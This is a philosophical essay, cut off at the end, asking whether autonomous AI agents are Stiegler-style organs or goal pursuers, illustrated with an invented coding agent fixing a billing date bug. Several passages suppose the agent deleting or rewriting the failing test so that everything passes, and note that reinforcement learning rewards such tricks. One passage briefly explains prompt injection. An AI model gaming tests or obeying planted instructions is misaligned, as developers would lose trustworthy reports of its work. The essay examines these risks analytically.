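# Are autonomous AI agents organs? General organology and goal-directed AI

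## What general organology calls an organ, and what an AI agent is

General organology is a method for studying human beings together with the things they make. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) built it around the claim that tools, writing, machines and computers are organs, meaning parts that human life has produced outside the body and that the body and mind need in order to work as they do. An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained model chooses an action, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and chooses again. The term came into wide use in the second half of 2024. People use such systems to write program code, search the web or book travel, often for long stretches without anyone telling the system what to do next.

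The word "organ" may not fit an AI agent. An organ has a function within a larger whole, as the heart pumps blood round a body. We don't ask what goals a heart has of its own, but the question comes more naturally with an agent, because when one route to a result is closed, the agent takes another. Philosophers usually use "goal-directedness" to mean reaching the same end by different means when circumstances change, and this seems to belong to the whole animal more than to its parts.

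People who see an AI agent as an organ ask which whole it belongs to and who looks after it there, while people who see it as a pursuer of goals ask what its goals are and how it got them. Both descriptions can be true of the same thing (a soldier is part of an army and also has purposes), so the dispute is mostly about whether the organ description leaves out something important. One position is that it leaves out nothing, and that an agent is a technical organ like a plough or a book, only more elaborate. Another is that agents have goals and are therefore more than organs. A third keeps the word "organ" but changes the theory to make room for machines that organise themselves.

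Stiegler's wording leans towards the first view. In a text that appeared online after his death, Stiegler (2023) asks what the function of "what is today called 'artificial intelligence'" should be. In asking this, he treats AI as the sort of thing that has a function and leaves it to someone else to say which one.

### Three levels

Outside philosophy, organology is the study of musical instruments, and an instrument is a useful example for understanding general organology. A violin is a made object, but years of playing it reshape the player's hand and ear, and conservatoires and orchestras decide which ways of playing count as good. Studying the violin only as a wooden box with strings would miss nearly everything that makes it a violin.

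Stiegler (2020), in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, presents general organology as a platform on which separate disciplines could agree about how to analyse human affairs. Its psychosomatic level covers the organs of the body and mind, including the brain; its artefactual level covers technical organs, from flint tools to smartphones; and its social level covers organisations such as schools, courts and companies. He calls these levels parallel but "indissociable", because a human bodily organ always works in some relationship with artificial organs, social organisations prescribe that relationship, and the artificial organs in turn shape those organisations. The levels therefore do more than influence one another, and an analysis cannot begin with one and add the others afterwards.

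Reading shows how this works. Stiegler relies here on Maryanne Wolf, a scholar of reading, who argues in *Proust and the Squid* that no part of the brain evolved for reading. A child who learns to read reorganises brain tissue that evolved for other jobs, under the pressure of an artefact, the alphabet, and an institution, the school, which keeps the child practising for years. A neuroscientist who looked only at the brain would find a reading circuit but could not explain why it was there, while a historian who looked only at the alphabet would miss the change in the brain.

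Biology determines the function of a heart but not of a book. Stiegler takes this point from Alfred Lotka, a mathematician and biologist who in 1945 distinguished the organs that species grow in their bodies from the organs that humans make. Stiegler adds that biology does not supply the rules by which artificial organs work together, so people have to work them out through law, custom, education and prices. An artificial organ therefore has a function only under some arrangement among people, and that arrangement can be bad. Lotka, writing at the end of the Second World War, thought that humanity had perfected its instruments for sensing and acting while its capacity to adjust action to good ends had fallen far behind.

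A technical organ can belong to a whole larger than one person. Stiegler calls a human being equipped with artificial organs a simple exorganism. A complex exorganism is a collection of such people who share artificial organs, such as a family, a workshop, a city, a country or, since the nineteenth century, an industrial company. A pair of glasses belongs to a simple exorganism, while a railway's signalling system belongs to a complex one and is not the organ of any single passenger or driver.

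### What writing shows

Five of Stiegler's terms come up constantly in arguments about AI, and writing illustrates all of them.

Exosomatization, from the Greek for "outside" and "body", is the evolution of life by the production of organs outside the body. Other animals evolve mostly through changes to their limbs, teeth or eyes, but over the last two or three million years human evolution has increasingly happened through tools. Stiegler describes this as life continuing "by means other than life". He counts everything exteriorised in this way as technical, including language. Writing is then an organ in a fairly literal sense, because it stores memories outside the skull as nervous tissue does inside it, and the marks outlast the person who made them.

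Tertiary retention is memory held in an artefact. Stiegler's term extends a distinction made by the German philosopher Edmund Husserl. To follow a spoken sentence, a listener has to hold on to its beginning until it ends, which Husserl called primary retention. Recalling the sentence the next morning is secondary retention. Stiegler adds a third kind, such as the listener's notes, which exists outside anybody's mind. It changes the other two, because someone who rereads the notes will listen differently to the next lecture. Even a flint axe counts, since an archaeologist can recover from its shape the gestures that produced it, although it preserves them by accident, whereas writing is meant to preserve thoughts.

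Gorny and Radman (2022), in *The Epiphylogenetic Turn and Architecture*, sum up Stiegler's early work as the claim that the "what" invents the "who": material surroundings form the person who then seems to be their master. Stiegler applies this to Marx's remark that the worst architect differs from the best of bees in having the building in his head before he makes it. He thinks Marx got this wrong and contradicted his own earlier work with Engels. For Stiegler, the architect's knowledge lies in instruments, in plans and in the buildings the architect has lived in and walked through. This is probably too strong if it means that nothing of interest goes on in the head. It still matters for AI agents, because a natural argument that an agent has no plans of its own is that its plans came from elsewhere, and on Stiegler's account the architect's did too.

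The Greek word *pharmakon* means both remedy and poison. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates uses it for writing, which helps memory but leads people who rely on it to stop exercising their memory. Stiegler extends this to every technique. He also says no one can ever remove the poison and keep the remedy. He disagrees on this point with the Marxists, who in his view treated the harm done by machines as a by-product of class relations that a change of ownership would cure. He says people can only struggle against the harmful side, which means knowing how to live with the technique.

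Proletarianization happens when people's knowledge passes into a machine and they lose it. Marx and Engels described it among factory workers, whose skill passed into the loom and left them to tend it. Stiegler treats Socrates's complaint about writing as the earliest version of the same idea, and he divides the history of proletarianization into three stages. In the nineteenth century, machines took over the knowledge of how to make things. In the twentieth, broadcasting and marketing eroded the knowledge of how to live. In the twenty-first, digital systems are taking over theoretical knowledge. Proletarianization can lead to poverty, but a well-paid programmer who can no longer read her own program would also count. All knowledge depends on people putting it outside themselves, and the problem begins when nobody takes it back in. A pupil who writes out a proof and then works through it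 until she could do it alone has gained by writing, but if she files the paper and forgets the proof, the knowledge is only on the paper.

Disautomatization is breaking with an automatic behaviour by interpreting or deciding. Stiegler's example is a written law. A statute applies to everyone automatically, but a judge or jury has to interpret it for the case at hand. Each interpretation puts the automatic application in question, and over time case law changes what the statute means. Disautomatization also depends on something automatic. Without a fixed text the judge would have nothing to interpret, just as a reader who still has to spell out each letter cannot yet disagree with the author. Stiegler makes the same point with Wikipedia, where software bots tidy what contributors write. The site would not function properly without the bots, and the bots would have nothing to do without the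 contributors, so people gain some autonomy through heteronomy, or being governed by something outside oneself. Stiegler denies that machines can disautomatize, for reasons related to desire. His translator Ross (2024), in *Too Soon / Too Late*, likewise distinguishes the recursions of AI from the kind of expectation that involves desire.

### Four kinds of matter

Where AI belongs in this scheme depends on a classification from Stiegler's 2019 lectures, in which he says a materialist has to reckon with four kinds of matter. Inorganic matter, such as a stone, is what physics studies. Organic matter is living tissue. Organised inorganic matter is non-living matter that somebody has shaped, such as a flint axe or a printed page. The fourth kind is organic matter that practice or breeding has disorganised and reorganised. It includes wheat and cattle, which farmers have altered by selection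 since the Neolithic, and the educated human brain, which alphabets and instruments have rearranged.

Stiegler cares most about organised inorganic matter. In *Capital*, Marx called for a history of technology to match Darwin's history of living organs, and Stiegler thinks this implied a kind of matter that belongs to neither physics nor biology. Artefacts are not alive, but they form lineages and change over generations, and human beings cannot survive without them.

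Stiegler's claims imply that AI belongs to the same class. He uses "tertiary retention" for every form of organised inorganic matter. He describes the computer chip as matter organised at a microscopic scale to carry digital tertiary retention, and he treats the spread of artificial intelligence as the present stage of exosomatization. If these claims are right, a running AI system is organised inorganic matter, like the axe and the page.

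Stiegler anticipates the objection that a program is information rather than matter because the same program can run on different chips. He rejects it, arguing that people who speak of information as if it existed independently of its supports have forgotten that nobody has ever encountered any without a support. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, and copying the file means arranging another piece of silicon or magnetic film in the same pattern. An opponent can accept this and still say that the pattern explains the behaviour, since the behaviour stays the same when the silicon changes. The opponent seems to be right on this narrow point. Stiegler's remark is more useful as a reminder that somebody has to build, power and own the support.

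Stiegler's classification also leaves open whether an agent pursues goals, because it sorts things by what they consist of and how they came to have their shape, not by what they do. An axe lies still until someone lifts it, a thermostat acts alone but always in the same way, and an agent may try several ways of doing a job. In Stiegler's scheme, all three are organised inorganic matter.

Stiegler comes closer to the behaviour in a passage of the lectures that describes an automaton as a technical object with relatively autonomous movement. His example of this autonomy is a laptop that runs for twelve hours on its battery, which is less odd in French because *autonomie* is the ordinary word for battery life. Elsewhere in the same course he calls knowledge autonomous when it "finds its own law within itself". The word therefore has two very different meanings, running for a long time unplugged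 and living by a law of one's own. Much of the talk about "autonomous agents" shifts from the first meaning to the second.

### How people build an agent

An AI agent is built around a model. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers collect an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, including books, web pages, program code, forum threads and manuals. Software splits the text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The network receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of such steps, the network can continue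 almost any text plausibly, which requires it to have learned a good deal about grammar, dates, chemistry and how programmers fix bugs.

Stiegler calls this cutting-up grammatization, a term he uses for any process that turns a continuous flow into separate, reproducible pieces, as the alphabet does with speech and the machine tool does with a craftsman's gestures. Tokens fit the description well. A trained model could also be described as a tertiary retention made out of other tertiary retentions, since it is trained on the written record. Stiegler died two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the application to tokens and weights is an extension of his idea.

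A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as following instructions. CIANum's *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026), a note by a French advisory council on AI and digital technology, stresses that much of recent progress comes from what engineers do after this first training. They retrain the model on narrower material, such as medical or legal texts. They also have people rate its answers, then adjust it towards the preferred ones.

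A further stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks, matters more for agents. The model repeatedly attempts a task that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass certain tests. Each attempt is a string of actions, and the checker scores the string as a whole. In the simplest version of the method, the training program then raises the probability of every action in a string that scored better than average and lowers it in one that scored worse. For example, the model becomes more likely to look at the error message before changing the code because strings that begin that way succeed more often, even though nobody wrote that rule down. People, or programs that people set up, choose the tasks and write the checker. The method rewards whatever satisfies the checker, including tricks that the checker's author did not think of.

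After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, and the model can only output text. To open a file or send a message, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop to run in. CIANum divides such software into four layers. The application layer is what the user sees, typically a chat window. The orchestration layer puts the steps in order and calls other programs to perform them. The reasoning layer weighs the alternatives, somewhat as a cook consults recipes. The evaluation layer checks the result, either automatically or by asking the user. This division fits office automation better than a present-day coding agent, where few recipes are stored and the model itself writes out the next step, but it helps show how much of an "agent" is plain software.

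Function calls link the model to the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a list of tools with a description of each, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. When the model's output has the form of a request for a tool, the scaffold extracts the request, checks it against the permissions, carries it out if they allow it, and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model's output contains no request, the run reaches a limit on time or money, or a person interrupts. So far, saying that the model "chooses" an action means only that its output requests that action rather than another it could have requested.

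Memory in such a system is mostly writing. At every turn the model receives the whole record of the run, up to a maximum length called the context window. CIANum lists longer context windows among the main reasons agents have become practical. On a long job the record outgrows the window, so the scaffold usually replaces the older part with a summary, or the model writes notes in a file and requests them later. Because the run does not change the model's weights, the system depends on its notes, much as Socrates feared people would come to depend on theirs.

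In the 1960s, Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that perceived its surroundings, planned and acted. CIANum treats it as a forerunner of today's agents. The council regards the recent wave as an evolution of software and infrastructure, with no single breakthrough behind it. It prefers the phrase "agentic AI" to "AI agents", because the latter leads people to think they must choose between automation and human control, when in practice humans step in at many points. An organologist would similarly describe the arrangement rather than the device.

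The council also reports a scale of five degrees of autonomy. Programs of the first degree follow fixed rules, such as a car's cruise control. Those of the second can extract information from documents or images. In the third, several of these programs work in a chain and people validate the outcome, as when a bank checks a new customer's identity and prepares a credit decision. In the fourth, the software takes the initiative and prepares decisions for human approval, such as a hospital system that predicts arrivals and proposes how to allocate staff. A system of the fifth degree would run from end to end without guidance or approval, learn continually, and decide its own objectives. According to CIANum, no system had reached the fifth degree as of February 2026.

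The top of this scale combines conditions that can occur separately. A system might work all night without anyone's approval on an objective that its user typed the evening before. It would have a great deal of autonomy in the sense that applies to the laptop battery but perhaps none in the sense of having a law of its own, and it would not fit well anywhere on the scale. A coding agent left to do a job on its own is roughly in this position.

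### A failing test

A small company uses a billing program to calculate when invoices are due. A colleague has written a test, a few lines of code that check whether the program makes an invoice dated 31 January due on 28 February. The test fails, so a developer opens a coding agent and asks it in one sentence to make the test pass. The run described below is invented but ordinary.

1. The model requests the command that runs the test. The scaffold runs it and returns an error message: the calculation has arrived at 31 February, a date that does not exist.
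2. The model requests the file with the calculation in it. The code adds one to the month and leaves the day alone.
3. The model rewrites the calculation with the help of a popular add-on library for dates, and runs the test again. It fails with a different message, because nobody has installed that library on this machine.
4. The model requests permission to download the library. The scaffold refuses, since the company's settings forbid downloads.
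5. The model rewrites the calculation again, using only what comes with the programming language: keep the day, or take the last day of the new month if that is earlier. A file of instructions that the team keeps in the project says to run every test before finishing, and the model requests the full set. The January test passes. An older test, about invoices issued in December, now fails, because the new version no longer moves on to the next year.
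6. The model adds the missing step and runs the full set once more. Everything passes.

The model then writes a two-sentence description of the change. This output contains no tool request, so the scaffold ends the loop. The developer reads the description and accepts the change.

The table lists what the run needed, who or what supplied it, and which of Stiegler's three levels the supplier belongs to. Stiegler never analysed a coding agent, so the last column extends his scheme.

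| What the run needed | Who or what supplied it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The developer's sentence, together with the colleague's test, which fixes what counts as success | Psychic (what the developer wanted) and technical (the test) |
| The tools | The firm that makes the agent wrote the scaffold; the programming language and the test runner came from other people | Technical |
| The permissions | The billing company's settings, which the scaffold enforces | Social, by way of a technical organ |
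| The knowledge | Pretraining text (how calendars and date libraries work), reinforcement learning (looking at the error before editing), the project's files, the error messages | Technical, from the writing and coding of very many people |
| The stopping rule | The scaffold, which stops at an output without a tool request; the team's instruction to run every test; the developer, who could have interrupted | All three |

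On this evidence, the organ description works well. Each row leads back to people or to artefacts they made, and the agent belongs to an easily identified whole, the billing company, which is a complex exorganism with a developer, a code base and a rule about downloads.

Two things in the run fit the table less well. One is the change of course between the fourth turn and the fifth. The developer supplied the end and the company supplied the obstacle, but no person decided to do without the library, and the developer may not have known the library existed. The model's weights produced that step in response to a refusal, and it served the same end by another means, which is what goal-directedness was supposed to be.

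The other is that the model left the test alone. At the fourth turn it could have requested a change to the test, so that it expected whatever date the program produced, or deleted it. The developer's sentence did not rule this out. She assumed that the agent would repair the program, as she would have assumed of a human colleague. Whether a model's output respects such an unspoken condition depends on its training and on what the team put in the instruction file. The company's permissions would not have prevented the change either if they allowed edits to the test file. All the tests would have passed, and the scaffold would have ended the loop in the same way.

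## The case that AI agents are still organs

An organologist can accept everything that happened in the billing program, including the new route the agent took after the scaffold refused the download, and still call the agent an organ. The French philosopher Anne Alombert comes close to making this case, although she mostly discusses chatbots and says little about agents. She starts from Stiegler's work and has written a book on thinking with him. Her position is clearest in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), by Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, a conversation in which the other two question her about her work.

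### No unaided mind to compare with

Alombert thinks the phrase "artificial intelligence" rests on a hidden assumption that there is a purely human intelligence and a machine intelligence, and that the two compete. In her view nobody has ever had a purely human intelligence. People have thought with artefacts since they chipped flints, and ChatGPT is a recent example. She thinks the question worth studying is how a particular artefact changes the minds and groups that rely on it. For her, asking whether an algorithmic system is intelligent or stupid makes no more sense than asking whether a chair is sitting or standing.

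Stiegler had put the premise more bluntly in a lecture in Shanghai in 2018: "all noetic intelligence is artificial". By "noetic" he means the kind of intelligence that can reflect on things as what they are. It depends on artefacts, unlike the intelligence of other animals, which evolved in their bodies. He concludes that a machine doesn't stop being an organ when it outdoes people, since that is why people make it. They make cars to go faster than a runner, and bows to shoot arrows faster than a thrown stone. The American writer Kevin Kelly had called the pocket calculator a genius at mathematics. Stiegler answers that calculation is only a function, whereas a faculty such as judgement is social as well as psychic.

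Neither philosopher applies this to coding agents, but it extends easily to them. Suppose the developer remarks that the agent found the fault in four minutes and she would have needed an hour. In that hour she would have used the same test, the same error messages and probably a web search on how programmers add a month to a date. So she is comparing two arrangements of people and artefacts, and in one of them more of the steps run without her.

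Alombert also has a political reason for distrusting such comparisons. They usually assume that a person is a device that turns inputs into outputs, and if people are no more than that, it is hard to say why a company shouldn't replace them. She also borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon the caution that the same result doesn't imply the same process. He pointed out that a calculator and a person can reach the same sum by quite different operations, without even using the same number system.

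People have never thought without artefacts, but this doesn't show that no artefact could pursue anything itself. Children can't learn to talk without other people, yet we don't conclude that what a child says belongs to her parents. A company can also compare a developer using her usual tools with an agent using the same tools, and it probably does so before hiring. Alombert gives good reasons to ask who set up that comparison and who benefits from it, but these reasons don't settle what an agent is.

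Stiegler's own definition of intelligence makes the organ view harder to defend. In the Shanghai lecture he defines intelligence in general as the accomplishment of an aim, which need not be a conscious representation. An organologist who accepts this can't dismiss an agent's goal-directedness just because the agent doesn't consciously represent its goal. Stiegler was talking about living things and people equipped with artefacts, so he would presumably say that the aim belongs to the developer and the agent together.

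### The robot as a double

Alombert's February 2025 essay *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* draws on two older French philosophers to explain why people talk about machines as if they were persons. One of them, Simondon, criticised the "mythical representation of the robot" in a 1958 book. In this myth, machines are doubles of human beings, with a soul and a separate, autonomous existence, even though human beings design, build and use them.

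In a 1980 lecture, Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects, accepted scientists' use of the computer as a model for investigating the brain. But he objected that phrases such as "conscious machine" and "artificial intelligence" had moved from the laboratory into advertising, where a research model became propaganda. He thought this propaganda served to hide decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

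Alombert lists agency, intelligence and learning among the capacities that people ascribe to devices without noticing. Her example is the term "conversational agent", but the same complaint seems to apply to "AI agent". Suppose the coding agent had deleted the failing test and the billing company had sent out wrong invoices for a month. A manager might tell customers that the AI agent had made a mistake. This would leave out the colleague who let the agent edit test files, and perhaps the manager's own decision to stop requiring developers to read one another's changes.

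Stiegler mentions a real excuse of this kind in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*. After the 2008 crash, Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, had to explain why he had not acted. As Stiegler reads his defence, Greenspan argued that nobody can still theorise in an automated financial economy, and that he therefore had no responsibility to act.

Canguilhem's charge concerns how people use a description, but a description that is convenient for them can still be true. A general may blame a defeat on his officers' initiative, for example, and the officers may indeed have shown initiative. Calling an agent a tool can hide people's roles just as well. A vendor who insists that its agent is only a tool blames whoever was using it and leaves out the engineers who chose the training tasks. General organology accounts for these roles better than ordinary talk about tools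 does, because it includes the makers and institutions from the start.

### Calculating and choosing

Stiegler calls the computer an "artificial organ of automated categorization". It takes in digital records, sorts them and produces more records. He accepts this as a kind of understanding, in Kant's sense of the analytical part of the mind, and agrees that people can delegate it, but he denies that they can delegate interpretation. To interpret is to decide between the possibilities that records open up. The records can't make that choice, "however automated they may be", because choosing means disautomatizing. Choosing brings about what he calls a bifurcation, a change that a system can't calculate by itself.

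The invoices illustrate what Stiegler means, although he doesn't discuss software. One month after 31 January could mean 28 February, the last day of the next month, or 3 March, 31 days later. The colleague who wrote the test chose 28 February, perhaps because a customer had complained. In Stiegler's terms, the colleague interpreted and the agent analysed, since the agent only had to make the program agree with a date that somebody had already chosen. Stiegler allows machines to do some checking, as long as the categories are already in place. Running the full set of tests is that sort of checking, but deciding that the company needs a different rule for short months is not.

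Writing helps people make such decisions, as it does with a statute. Ross, introducing Stiegler's *The Neganthropocene* (2018), attributes this to the exactness of the alphabet. A test is exact in the same way. Because it gives a date, somebody at the company can point to it and say the date is wrong.

Stiegler's claim that no automatic system chooses may be true only by definition. If choosing means breaking with automatism, the claim follows from his use of the word and not from any fact about machines. He needs a separate reason for it, and he looks for one in desire.

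In Ross's memorial lecture for Stiegler, desire forms when people put off satisfying a drive for long enough that its aim can change. Stiegler's example came from his own time in prison. A long sentence deprives prisoners of nearly everything, and some turn that deprivation into study or another activity they had not wanted before. Ross connects this with final causes, the ends people act for. He describes computation as working through efficient causes, in which one state brings about the next, and as taking in only data that is already in the right format.

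Stiegler illustrates what goes missing with software made by IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris. It sang the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with every note exactly right, and the result was unbearable. The performance needed faults, and somebody had to listen, dislike it and want something else. In the billing example, the developer could similarly have read the error message and decided that monthly billing was more trouble than it was worth, but nothing in the agent's run was likely to change its goal.

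Stiegler can therefore admit that the agent found another means when the scaffold refused the library. On his view, finding a new route to a fixed end is still calculation, and decision concerns the end. This distinction is coherent, but a great deal of human work also consists of finding means to ends that other people have fixed. A programmer who spends her day making tests pass isn't interpreting much either. Stiegler would agree, and would say that her job had already proletarianized her. His distinction is then between two kinds of activity, and he still has to show that machines are confined to calculation. He can't show this by pointing out that an agent's ends come from outside, because he thinks human autonomy also depends on adopted heteronomy.

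Ross reports another argument, by Alombert and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, about novelty. ChatGPT gives different answers to the same request only because its engineers included a random element. Without it, an unchanged model would give the same output for the same input. A person who plays a record twice has two different experiences, because the first hearing has changed the listener. The argument works less well for an agent. The coding agent's second repair differed from its first mainly because the log of the run now contained an error message and a refusal. Its weights stayed the same, so it changed less substantially than the listener, but the change still depended on what had happened to it. The 2023 argument was about a chatbot and didn't need to cover this kind of change.

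### An organ of which firm?

The billing company is a complex exorganism, and in the Shanghai lecture Stiegler says that such groups last longer than the individuals in them. He also thought that they were prone to creating their own disorder, and that the job of politics was to resist their collapse. Stiegler never saw coding agents, so calling one an organ of such a company extends his idea. The billing company outlasts any one developer, and it needs someone or something to maintain its program. The agent does part of that work under settings the company chose, and the work makes sense only because the company has customers to bill.

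The difficulty is that the agent seems to belong to two companies, whereas a heart belongs to one body. The agent works for the billing company, but a vendor usually owns the weights and can replace them or withdraw the service. In a text published by Biennale Warszawa, Stiegler describes software and algorithms under the central control of a few platforms, based mainly in two countries. He says individuals have become functions of a "reticulated planetary exorganism". The developer might fit this description. If she spends her day approving changes, she supplies a function that the vendor's product still needs, so calling her an organ of the vendor would be about as justified as calling the agent an organ of her employer.

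People who describe agents as organs look for effects that a test of the agent's abilities would miss. One is the loss of skill, which Stiegler calls proletarianization. If the developer accepts the repair without reading it, the company has a correct program, but nobody there knows how it handles December. Alombert cites a preprint by MIT researchers in which people accustomed to writing with ChatGPT found it much harder to write on their own. She concedes that the study may not be representative, and it covered essay writing, so it is weak evidence about programmers. She advises learning the older technique before relying on the newer one, as children learn to count on their fingers and do written multiplication before they use a calculator.

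Ownership also matters. In the 2025 essay, Alombert blames near-monopolies for most of the harm done by generative AI, and the technology itself for much less. She contrasts ChatGPT, whose users can only type something in and receive something back, with Wikipedia, where contributors argue over articles under open rules and anyone can correct them. By 2026 she was insisting that changing how people use a product isn't enough, because the harm lies partly in what its makers designed it to do. She prefers small, specialised models for tasks that people have agreed to automate. For the billing company, this might mean running a modest model on its own machines and accepting a less capable agent.

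AI agents also concentrate decisions with their vendors. Alombert says that aligning AI with values presupposes agreement on those values, and she suspects that talk of alignment lets firms skip reaching it. The coding agent is a small example, since it left the failing test alone probably largely because of the vendor's training. If thousands of companies use the agent and few write an instruction on the point, one vendor has settled a question of workmanship for the rest. In an ordinary trade, people in many workshops would have argued about it.

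### When nobody reads the prompt

Alombert says little about agentic AI. In the 2026 conversation she mentions that its general use is coming and will transform a great deal, especially work, production and daily life. Later she gives it as an example of a security risk, because it is vulnerable to prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants an instruction in material the system will read, such as a web page, and the system acts on it as if its user had written it. She doesn't discuss where an agent's goals come from or whether it has any.

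A remark she makes about generative AI bears more directly on agents. She is most struck that one can now produce what looks like meaningful text without any interpretation. Someone can give a prompt generated by one AI system to another, whose output can serve as the prompt for a third, and so on without end. She can't quite find the right description for this, but suggests that it is something like the potential automation of our symbolic surroundings. By "symbolic" she means language and the other media through which people relate to one another. She wasn't talking about agents, but an agent's loop works in much this way, with the output at one turn leading to the input at the next.

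The chain supports her in one respect. She holds that nobody can automate interpretation, and her example is a process that contains none. As an example of the damage its absence has done, she cites a report in *The Atlantic* about a large machine-learning conference in 2026 that received a flood of submissions, many generated by AI. The organisers had too few reviewers and used AI for reviewing too, and some researchers got back reviews that quoted passages their papers didn't contain.

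But chains don't always go wrong. Suppose the billing company connects three agents. One reads customers' complaints and writes tests, another changes the program until the tests pass, and a third approves the changes. A customer complains about an invoice due on 3 March, and by that evening the company's rule is to bill everyone on the last day of the month. On Alombert's view, nobody has interpreted the complaint or decided on the rule, but customers have a new rule, and it may be a sensible one.

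She could say that a person did decide, namely whoever connected the agents. This is Canguilhem's answer, and it is a good one about responsibility, but it doesn't explain well how the company came to prefer 28 February, since that person may never have thought about February. She could also say that what happened was not really interpretation. But then a company can often do without interpretation, which is more worrying than her own conclusion and makes it harder to claim that machines can't replace interpretation. I think the example challenges her position more than it supports it, though she noticed the difficulty herself.

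### Probable text and reinforcement learning

Alombert's account of how these systems work is the part of her argument most open to a technical objection. In the 2025 essay she says that language models calculate the most probable sequence of signs for a request, much as a phone completes a message, and that because they predict what is likeliest from past data, they systematically eliminate whatever is rare or original. This describes pretraining reasonably well, but not reinforcement learning on tasks, which plays a large part in making agents.

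An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that in the pretraining text, programmers who meet an error message edit the code at once 70% of the time and read the surrounding file first 30% of the time. A pretrained model will reproduce roughly those proportions. Suppose also that attempts that begin with editing pass the checker 30% of the time, and attempts that begin with reading pass 80% of the time. The average pass rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 45%. Reading first does better than that average, so in the simplest version of the method, with a step size of one, a typical update raises its probability from 30% to about 35%. Further updates push it towards certainty, until the model nearly always reads first, though programmers in the pretraining text did so only 30% of the time.

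The model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it still formally predicts. But the probabilities now reflect which outputs scored well, which can be rare in the record, and no longer estimate what people would have written. The philosopher Catherine Malabou, whom Ross quotes, changed her mind about computers partly because of programs that improvise new moves in Go. Ross also reports Yuk Hui's view that ChatGPT does "more than just pattern matching", since a learning machine improves its own model of decision-making. Neither was discussing coding agents, but reinforcement learning on tasks fits what they say better than it fits Alombert's comparison with a telephone.

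The organ view can hold without that comparison. Bishop (2023), in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*, describes the late Stiegler as opposed to the way economists use calculation, in which averages circulate as performance indicators and steer what people do. A pass rate is also an indicator that somebody chose. Applied to agents, Stiegler's objection would be that training replaces the average of what people wrote with a score that a few engineers defined, which concentrates decisions further.

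The reply is weaker when the model finds a trick. If the model learns to pass a test by deleting it, the engineer who wrote the checker didn't choose that behavior and would probably have forbidden it if she had thought of it.

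## The case that AI agents pursue goals and are more than organs

The coding agent in the billing company can stop a test from failing by deleting it, but that can hardly be its function there. People who think agents are more than organs can start from this case, because the agent seems to pursue a goal other than the one the company uses it for.

### From the kidney to the coding agent

A kidney's function is to filter the blood and keep the body's water in balance, and it holds back water when a person has drunk too little. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature by switching the heating on and off, and it leaves the heating on for longer if somebody opens a window. The coding agent changed its plan when the scaffold blocked the download. The kidney and the thermostat also adjust to changed conditions, so on the usual definition they too seem slightly goal-directed.

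Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that having a function and having a goal are two ways of being subject to a standard. A glacier can't grind down a valley badly, because no standard applies to it. A heart can beat badly, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood, but a heart isn't an agent. A function sets a standard for a component, whereas a goal sets one for the activity of a whole system. The organ view treats the coding agent as a component of the company. To show that it is more than that, one has to find a standard that applies to the agent as a whole, which it could have alongside its function in the company.

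### Would it have acted differently?

In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a permissive account of what it takes to have beliefs and goals. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and working out what it would rationally do. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance, and he thinks a thing has beliefs and goals if this method reliably predicts its behaviour. He allows that even a thermostat qualifies in a minimal way.

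The stance works well on the coding agent. Nobody could have predicted its fifth turn by inspecting billions of weights, and someone relying on the scaffold's manual could have predicted only that some tool request was likely. But anyone who assumed the agent was trying to make the test pass, and knew the scaffold had blocked the download, would have guessed that the agent would do without the library. Researchers disagree about whether the stance is more than a convenience. According to the survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), some think that describing artificial agents by their intentions can explain their actions better, much as it does with people, while others call this anthropomorphic and unscientific.

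One problem with the stance is that it can fit things by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Describing the rock as trying to stop the water would predict its behaviour perfectly. In *Discovering Agents* they rule out such cases by asking what would happen if circumstances changed. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would change the price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would not adjust to a wider pipe. They therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently.

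Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it chooses left, the chance is 30%. If the experimenter swaps the two cheese probabilities, these chances swap too, and a mouse that has learned this over many trials will go left. It will also learn to go left if the cheese probabilities stay the same but the ice sends it the wrong way more than half the time.

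The method can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the mouse's position was valuable only as a means to the cheese, which was valuable for its own sake.

They didn't discuss coding agents, but the method also applies to the billing program. The agent's edit corresponds to the mouse's choice, the due date the program calculates to the mouse's position, and a passing test to the cheese. Four changes are worth trying, and the agent has to be able to find out about each one, as the mouse did.

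1. Change how edits affect the date. In the run, the agent gave up the library because it couldn't download it. If the company had allowed downloads, the library version would probably have worked and the agent would have kept it.
2. Change which date passes. If the colleague had written 3 March into the test instead of 28 February, the agent would have seen that date in the error message and would probably have written a calculation that adds 31 days.
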